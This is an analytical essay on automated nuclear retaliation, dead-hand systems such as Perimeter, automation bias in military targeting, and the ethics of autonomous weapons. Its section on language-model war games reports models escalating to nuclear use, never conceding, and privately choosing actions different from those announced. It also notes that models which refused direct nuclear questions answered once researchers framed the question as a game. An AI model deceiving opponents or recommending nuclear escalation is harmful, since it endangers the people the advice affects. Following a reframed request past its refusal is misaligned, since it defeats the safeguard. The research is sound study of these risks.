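4. The attacks that automation deters would do more expected harm than the accidents it causes.

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an enemy. Suppose the enemy values the gain from an attack at *G* and the harm from retaliation at *K*, and puts the chance of retaliation at *r*. Attacking is worthwhile only if *G* > *rK*, so any *r* above *G*/*K* should deter it. If the harm would be ten times the gain, any chance above 10 per cent should be enough. Raising *r* from 90 to 99 per cent would change the enemy's decision only if it considered the gain at least nine-tenths as large as the harm from nuclear retaliation.

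An automated system meant to retaliate if an attack kills a country's leaders can wait until warheads have exploded. But a system meant to respond when leaders would have too little time to decide has to launch while the incoming missiles are still in the air, so a false alarm can trigger it.

A machine's steadiness helps only if its information is correct. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." It would be just as untroubled about retaliating when nobody had attacked. A machine is also vulnerable because it depends on sensors and radio links that an enemy can destroy or hack.

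### A dead hand for the United States

A dead hand is a device that acts when its operator no longer can, like the switch that stops a tram if the driver lets go. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposes one for American nuclear forces. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a RAND engineer quoted in the paper thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. Russia and China are also building stealthy, low-flying weapons that radar may miss.

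Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that can absorb a first strike, for instance by moving missiles from silos to trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Or it could station missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they too have little time to respond and more reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin find drawbacks in all three and add a fourth option, an AI system that detects an attack, picks one of the responses the president has approved in advance and directs the launch. They do not insist on this option, and their main complaint is that existing plans do not deal with the shrinking time to respond.

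Absorbing a strike before responding is a better option than they allow. They object that many Americans would die before any response, but an automatic launch would not save those people either. They also fear that a strike would kill the leadership and damage the command system. That worry is serious, but a machine that waits for explosions before launching would address it, as would officers with authority to act. Speed does not help against a stealthy missile, because a computer cannot respond to something that no sensor has detected.

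*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, written by Lowther and McGiffin for War on the Rocks five years later, describes the system in more detail. Soon after the election, a new president would go through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response on its own. In a crisis, a president would switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so.

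Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so one who had used the manual mode to think through the options in peacetime would be better prepared. But this benefit does not require a machine that can launch weapons. In automatic mode, the software would determine that an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled, although Lowther and McGiffin maintain that their design does not give AI the authority to decide. The president would have decided months or years earlier how to respond to a hypothetical attack, without knowing what had led to the crisis.

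As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before data went forward, and any disagreement would go to a person. Different designs might well catch an ordinary software fault, but probably not false data that reached all of them, like the test scenario of 1979. Sending disagreements to a person is also awkward, because the case for the system assumes that people will not have enough time.

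Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, favour a cautious use of AI in nuclear command. They object both to dismissing the subject as crazy and to vague calls for an "automated strategic response system", a phrase from the 2019 article. Other critics, whose views Schwartz and Horowitz summarise, point out that a program would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from. Lowther and McGiffin partly agree, noting that a program can master the game of Go by playing it over and over, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. Critics also warn that hackers might trigger a launch or disable the system before an attack. An automated error can spread very fast, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about a trillion dollars in minutes before the market recovered. Even among scholars who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces,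 nearly all see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions to use the weapons.

### Perimeter and its duty officers

The Soviet Union built the best-known dead hand, Perimeter. In the usual account, it stayed off until leaders activated it in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and could no longer reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, three officers staffed the bunker in 1985, when the system came into service. The officers could fire command missiles, whose radio transmitters would broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles even if the silo crews were dead.

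Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the officers were necessary. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records their conflicting accounts. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet rocket forces, said in 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command missiles and that nobody needed to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, he replied that it was switched off and would be switched on only in a crisis.

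Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but that it was "never realized". He said that his superiors had approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) also includes an account from General Andrian Danilevich, who said that the Soviets had studied automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said that the trigger existed but was only for crises.

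The accounts largely agree on the command missiles but differ over what could fire them. The version in which duty officers would decide seems the most likely. It fits Surikov's story, and West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, also said people would make the decision. But the two interviews survive only as summaries from notes, and Russia has not opened the records. If Surikov and Danilevich were right, Soviet commanders who greatly feared an American first strike still refused to let sensors launch the missiles.

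Perimeter may still exist. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of the rocket forces, as saying that it works and has been improved. He added that it could launch only the missiles that survived the enemy's attack. Such a system can deliver a launch order after the leaders are dead, but it cannot protect the missiles from attack.

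### Giving officers the authority in advance

A government can also prepare for the death of its leaders without automation, by authorising officers to launch in defined circumstances. According to *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various forms. The danger is that an officer launches without good reason.

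An officer can use evidence that no designer thought of. For example, an officer in a bunker who has lost contact with Moscow could turn on a radio and find the capital's stations still playing music. The officer might also refuse to launch after a real attack, which supporters of automation consider a weakness. Yet a government can make retaliation likely without making any one officer certain to act. If three bunkers have authority to launch and each has a 70 per cent chance of acting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. However, if each also has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching by mistake, the combined risk of a mistaken launch rises to nearly 0.3 per cent.

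In its semi-automatic form, Perimeter limits this risk by giving officers launch authority only after leaders have activated the system, sensors have detected explosions and the link to the leadership has failed. Rogue officers therefore cannot use it in peacetime. A fully automatic trigger would add only the certainty that the people in the bunker could not refuse to launch. That would be a small gain in deterrence, and it would remove the last person who could notice a mistake.

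### Weighing deterrence against accidents

Let *a* be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without automation, and Δ the amount by which automation lowers it. Let ε be the yearly chance of accidental launch that automation adds. If *L*ₐ is the loss from an attack and *L*ₑ the loss from an accident, automation pays only if

Δ*L*ₐ > ε*L*ₑ

An accidental launch would probably lead to nuclear war, as an attack would, so the two losses may be about equal. In that case, the condition is that Δ exceeds ε. Δ can never be larger than *a*, because automation cannot prevent more attacks than would have happened without it. If *a* is 0.1 per cent and automation halves it, the system has to cause fewer than one accidental launch in 2,000 years on average. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from operating experience alone would take about 6,000 years without an accident.

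The case for automation is strongest for a system that is on only in a crisis. If a crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of attack and the system halves it, the system reduces the overall risk as long as its chance of an accident during that crisis is below 1 per cent. But the first real crisis would be the first time the system had full control of armed missiles while both sides were moving forces and sending out confusing signals.

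The inequality also assumes that an attack does the same damage with or without the machine. Korobushin said that Dead Hand would launch every remaining missile. If an attack was limited, or came from one commander acting alone, a leader might want to answer in kind or try to stop the war. Let *M* be the average extra loss, per attack, if the machine prevents this. The condition becomes

Δ*L*ₐ > ε*L*ₑ + (*a* − Δ)*M*

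A system with several responses, such as the one Lowther and McGiffin propose, should have a smaller *M*, provided it classifies the attack correctly.

Nobody can observe Δ, because when no attack comes, the reason might be the machine, the submarines, or that nobody meant to attack. Δ also depends on what a country already has. A country with secure submarines already gives an enemy plenty to fear, so a machine adds little. The Soviet Union had a better case for a machine, because its geography made submarines hard to deploy, as Burr and Savranskaya report, and it relied more on land-based missiles. The ChinaTalk discussion includes the claim that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

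ε is no easier to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a part fails, but they have no good way to count the situations they forgot to consider, and an adversary may be trying to create one. ε could even be negative. Leaders who trust a dead hand to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on warning, so they can wait to see whether an alarm is false. Lowther and McGiffin mention this as one likely purpose of Perimeter. This benefit would count strongly in favour of a system like Perimeter, which waits for explosions, but not of one that fires at the first sign of incoming missiles.

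### Secrecy

Automation can lower the chance of attack only if the enemy knows about it. A secret system adds nothing to the enemy's fear of retaliation but still carries the risk of accident. For this reason, Yarynich called it "utter stupidity" to keep Dead Hand secret.

American strategy under President Carter was understood to include early strikes on the Soviet leadership. Korobushin said in an interview that Dead Hand would have made such strikes futile, but he said this in December 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. An American planner who had never heard of the system could not have been deterred by it. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States did learn of Perimeter and used its doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly, but they do not say when. Even a secret system could still have calmed the Soviet leaders.

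An automated retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it is switched on, so announcing it is not enough. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could hold a demonstration, or stake its reputation on public and private statements. A demonstration would prove that the system can launch, but not that it is still on or that the leader has no hidden way to stop it. Letting foreign inspectors examine the software might resolve those doubts, but it would also show them how to attack the system.

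### A survey of British MPs and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated threat more believable. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

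In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

In the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz also stated explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed this from the later surveys because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public read only one version of the threat, but there were too few MPs to split into groups, so they read both in random order.

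| Sample | Believed chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO acts | Support for military action despite the threat | Believed chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; strong opposition was 20% instead of 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
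| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Only the first survey found both main effects that Schwartz and Horowitz predicted. In their theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and people back down because they believe it. Automation made the MPs less willing to act, but it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that they thought a machine would make it easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down. Both explanations are plausible, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed them after seeing the results.

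The experiment is also limited to one country and one imaginary crisis, and most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision. Public opinion could still matter in a real crisis. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and British and American government employees more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. However, that experiment concerned using nuclear weapons, not yielding to someone else's threat.

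The results also do not give a value for Δ. A threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe, so automation could make it much more credible. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is easier to believe even without automation.

### Coercion and bluffing

Perimeter was meant to retaliate for an attack on the Soviet Union. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a government could instead use automation to protect a conquest by threatening anyone who comes to the victim's aid. Their results suggest that such a threat might work somewhat better than an ordinary one, so an aggressive leader would have some reason to try it.

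The danger of an accident would also be much greater than with Perimeter. A nuclear explosion is rare and leaves several kinds of evidence, while aircraft would be flying near Estonia every day of such a crisis. A system that launched when it detected strike aircraft would have to distinguish an attack from a patrol, and one mistake could start a nuclear war.

The threat might also fail. In the first survey, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents supported military action despite the threat. If NATO did act, a leader who had kept the decision could choose not to launch, but one who had really handed it over would get a nuclear war that he probably did not want. A leader would do better to announce an automatic system and secretly keep control of it.

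NATO governments would know this and might doubt the announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a doubtful claim could frighten people who see some chance that it is true. In their experiment, intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, so respondents had no such doubt and the results do not show how well a bluff would work. If bluffing became common, governments would learn to ignore such announcements, even true ones.

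## How well people and machines judge under time pressure

A person with the final say over a weapon prevents mistakes only if they can tell a false warning from a real one in the time available. Applying the human-check inequality requires knowing how often people can do this, which a few famous cases such as Petrov's and the *Vincennes* cannot show. Experiments provide better evidence, although few have involved soldiers.

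### What a real check requires

A person at the console can check a machine only if they have some information that did not come from it, enough time to use that information, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse without fear of punishment.

An operator who sees only a symbol labelled "missile" can press either button but has no basis for choosing between them. The radar track itself, a second sensor or a call to a controller who knows what is flying nearby would provide one, but a second operator looking at the same screen would add little.

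Software can speed up targeting without giving commanders more time to check each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps to identify targets. Twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 war in Iraq. In the war with Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to examine each target more carefully, but if they use it to strike more targets, each one may get less scrutiny than before.

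Competence means being good at the task and knowing how the machine tends to fail. Someone who is a worse judge than the machine will often do harm by overruling it.

An officer's authority to refuse depends partly on what happens afterward. If officers face disgrace for rejecting a real warning but can blame the computer for approving a false one, most will learn to approve. Kahn and colleagues cite research that suggests the opposite, because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But a captain who remembers the *Stark* may not count on such leniency. Even unbiased operators can fail as a check if standard procedure tells them to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants.

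### Experiments on trusting and distrusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than the person judging it. In the human-check inequality, automation bias lowers *v*, the share of false alarms caught, and algorithm aversion raises *w*, the share of real attacks wrongly vetoed.

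In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

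People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right, so skill at the task mattered too.

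Participants changed their minds more often in response to a well-tested human analyst than a well-tested algorithm, but an untested algorithm influenced them more than an untested analyst. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be the same deference people show to a colleague who seems to know better.

These figures show how often people changed their minds, which was right when the advice was correct. Participants also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft on average, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The experiment is more informative about who defers to AI than about how well a skilled operator would catch its errors.

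In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see that the advice was wrong.

| | Young members of the public | West Point cadets |
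|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Rough estimate of wrong advice caught (*v*) | 34% | 69% |

The last row is a rough estimate that does not appear in the study. It is the share of aircraft that people could identify on their own minus the share of cases in which they gave in to wrong advice. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true figures under pressure may be lower. In the earlier example of busy airspace with a 20 per cent chance of a real missile, a human check is worthwhile only if *v* is at least about 45 per cent, so it would be worth asking the cadets but not the public.

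The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make distrust far more common than deference. But they counted advice as followed only when a participant switched answers. By that count, if about half of the advice was correct, as the random design implies, cadets would have rejected it nearly nine times in ten when it was correct. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The study therefore offers fairly good evidence on automation bias but very little on distrust.

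It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more background in AI and more skill at the task, but adjusting for these differences, and for age and sex, did not remove the gap. Training could plausibly explain it, but so could the kind of person who applies to a military academy and gets in. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

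### From students to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from civilians at this task. The later study weakens that defence, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians had. But cadets are not an air-defence crew, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and later-career officers.

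Several features of the task probably make people look better at catching errors than they would be on duty. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system may be right for months. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants also gave their own answer before they received any advice, but a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first and may then interpret everything else to fit it. Finally, participants faced no incoming missile and no consequences for refusing the advice.

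A real crew may also have advantages that the experiment did not allow, such as knowing the flight schedule, recognising an aircraft's usual behaviour or being able to call headquarters. The net effect of these differences is uncertain, but it is discouraging that Patriot crews kept making similar mistakes in the Army's own tests after 2003.

The experiments also didn't test whether people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm, a mistake that matters a great deal in air defence, because participants always had an aircraft in front of them. An operator who stops watching the sky because the software is usually reliable would do fine in these experiments but could still miss an attack.

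Even the best-known military example of algorithm aversion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected that identification. But Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, so the case shows people misreading data under stress rather than refusing a machine's advice.

### War games between language models

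Language models could influence the advice that reaches a leader, so it matters how they handle a crisis, even though nobody is proposing that they decide on a nuclear launch, according to Payne (2026). For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves, over disputes such as a test of an alliance, a struggle for resources or fear of a first strike.

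In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. When one side took a nuclear step, even if only a signal, the other backed down a quarter of the time. In more than 650 choices, no model made a concession, and the most accommodating action any of them chose was a return to the starting position.

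Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two came from a rule meant to imitate accidents. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder, and it never moved an action down. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, questions how much this rule influenced the headlines about the study.

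The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model trying to win had little reason to concede anything, so the lack of concessions is less surprising than Payne finds it. The prompts encouraged escalation too. One leader's intelligence briefing described the opponent's appetite for risk as "dangerously high", and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

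In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won six of eight when the game had a fixed end. With a deadline, its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond an explicit threat of strategic attack. The deadline changed what the model could lose by waiting, and a strike on the last turn had no later consequences in the game. But the model did not have less time to think, so this was different from the time pressure a missile crew faces. Payne notes that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details.

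No humans played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. He instead compares the models with real leaders since 1945, who were not playing for points. According to a response in War on the Rocks, his study is more careful than most of the headlines about it.

A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war, and asked each model to recommend one of a fixed set of actions. The researchers varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Recommendations to either threaten or use them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE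 to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the gap between the two results arises because the 2 per cent is a share of single answers and the 95 per cent is a share of whole games. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the prompts, the different models and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

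Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same question. When asked an escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A leader who asked only once would not know whether the model would answer differently on another run. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

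Small changes to the question also affected the models' answers. On average, they chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies, though *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats or strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

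*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether language affects models' recommendations. Nine models read about a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch would win without retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

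League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their AI players to escalate, but at first the players did not. Their two nuclear-armed states, which had a long and bitter border dispute, staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns.

In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five AI models run invented nations, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack (described in a policy brief by Stanford's AI institute, HAI). The models tended to escalate suddenly and without a clear pattern, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed, but the game had no nuclear options.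 There is therefore still no good comparison of how readily people and current models would use nuclear weapons in the same game.

### Why good test results may not hold in war

A program that recognises targets can do well in tests and much worse in battle, even if nobody made a mistake in building it. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In a test with 1,000 of each, 98 per cent of the vehicles it labels as tanks are tanks. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, the same error rates mean it would find 9 or 10 of the tanks but also label 20 other vehicles as tanks, so only about a third of its tank labels would be right.

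An enemy can make this worse with netting and decoys. If netting cuts the recognition of real tanks to 50 per cent, and the enemy adds 20 decoys that fool the program 80 per cent of the time, the program labels 5 real tanks, 20 ordinary vehicles and 16 decoys as tanks, so about one label in eight is right.

Testers can include only the netting and decoys they know about. Before a war they may have few pictures of the enemy's newest equipment, and even fewer of it damaged, muddy or half hidden in a barn. Simulated pictures help only with variations the testers thought of. Once fighting starts, an army can collect real examples and retrain the program, but the enemy also learns which tricks work. Test scores therefore go out of date, and each new version needs testing again.

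A human check does not necessarily solve this. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so no participant could have verified the advice by looking. An operator watching a drone's camera feed has the same problem with a tank under netting. Kahn and colleagues add that AI errors now tend to look plausible, which makes them harder to catch than an obvious breakdown.

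Tests of language models have a similar weakness. GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained if Payne had tested it only in open-ended games. Newer versions have since replaced all three models he tested, so his results may not apply to the models in use today.

### What might make a check work

Separate sensors have the best record, although the evidence is historical. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed false attack warnings because satellites and radars showed nothing. For software in general, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a program's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A military could test the value of separate sensors directly by giving half of its crews the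 individual readings in a simulator and the other half a single combined picture.

Asking operators for their own judgment before they see the machine's may also help. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, so they cannot show how much difference it makes. It would take several seconds, which a commander reviewing a list of targets could easily allow but a ship's crew facing a sea-skimming missile could not.

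Training with false alarms should counter the habit of approving whatever a reliable machine proposes. The cadets' results and the 2016 review are consistent with this, but neither is a trial of such training. Crews who see too many fake alarms may dismiss a real one, so exercises should also simulate real attacks and score crews on both wrongly approving and wrongly dismissing an alarm. Exercises also have to stay out of the live warning system, because a test scenario there caused the false alarm of November 1979.

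The experimental evidence for adding decision time is fairly weak. In the nine-country study, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado but did not save Flight 655. These accidents suggest that extra time helps only if new evidence arrives and somebody looks at it.

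None of these experiments tested whether operators refuse more readily when refusal carries no penalty. A military could at least review approvals as strictly as refusals, so that approving a target is not safer for an operator's career. It could also include known false targets in exercises and count how many each crew rejects. If operators approve every target on a list, this test would show whether the software is very good or nobody is checking it.

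## Moral and legal reasons for keeping a human in the decision

Many people would object to letting a program kill even if it passed every such test, made fewer mistakes than a trained crew, and was therefore expected to cause less harm. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths, that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity, or that a machine will obey an order a person would refuse.

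### Who answers for the deaths

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft whose advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he asks who could be tried for the bombing.

Programmers are hard to blame when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, because they may have warned buyers that this sometimes happens, and they cannot predict everything a learning machine will do. A commander is responsible for stray artillery shells because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, punishing the commander means punishing him for a decision he did not control. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child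 soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but cannot be held fully responsible, and concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers shows that people can be responsible for killings by robots. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for the killings by children he armed. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, and so is arming a robot that isn't competent.

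Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in which nobody is to blame for a harm. An engineer must build a bridge to a required level of reliability, officials must set that level and inspect the work, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If everyone does so and a once-in-300-years flood still brings the bridge down, nobody is to blame. A weapon could likewise kill some civilians without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller would allow such a weapon if it put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if that risk were as low as the technology permits.

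Other writers respond by looking for a person who could take responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigns it to the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. That would give the victims' families someone to hold responsible, and volunteering makes the punishment less unfair, but it does not give the volunteer any control over the machine.

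A commander can answer Sparrow's objection if the defensive system is well understood. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons that find their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic knows roughly what it will fire at and can be held responsible for the result, as with artillery. But the captain has to understand the system. In the Tornado case, a person approved the shot, yet responsibility was spread among the programmers, the army that deployed the battery and the crew. Sparrow foresaw this difficulty. If a pilot fires because an AI has labelled an aircraft as hostile, it is still unclear who is responsible for the label.

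Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that opaque and unpredictable software would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable. Better records could help. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes that after each AI-recommended strike a unit record the model, its stated confidence and the checks people made.

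A state can also pay for harm without anyone being guilty of a crime. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states liable because possibly no individual had the intent that a crime requires. The 1996 settlement over Flight 655 is a partial precedent. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability.

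The responsibility argument is surprisingly weak against an automated nuclear launch. A president who switched on a dead hand would clearly be responsible for what it did, but there might be no court left to try him and no sum that could compensate the survivors. Simpson and Müller's bridge example suggests a better objection. They allow that some systems must never fail, because the consequences would be too serious. No engineer can promise that a system will never fail, so the risk may outweigh any value in building it. This objection is about risk, however, and it applies equally to a human president who launches on warning.

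### Dignity

The dignity argument applies even when the machine hits a lawful target. It holds that killing an enemy is permissible only if somebody recognises the enemy as a human being and takes the decision seriously. On this view, a machine cannot do this, so it wrongs the person it kills. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) attributes a version of this argument to the Holy See, among others. Sparrow's demand for responsibility has a similar basis, since he thinks that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin".

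But soldiers often kill people they have not considered as individuals. A gunner shelling a position 20 kilometres away never sees the people in it. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that someone at least decided to attack those people at that time, but so does a commander who sends an autonomous drone whose behaviour is well understood against a known position. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the related claim that autonomous weapons are wrong because machines can't act for the right reasons. And if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person, requiring a human decision would mean that more innocent people died.

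The argument barely applies to intercepting a missile with nobody aboard, because the machine isn't deciding to kill anyone. It does apply when the target has a crew, and both Phalanx and Patriot can engage aircraft. A navy could allow automatic fire only at uncrewed objects, but the Patriot shootdowns showed that this would protect pilots only if the system and its operators could tell crewed targets from uncrewed ones.

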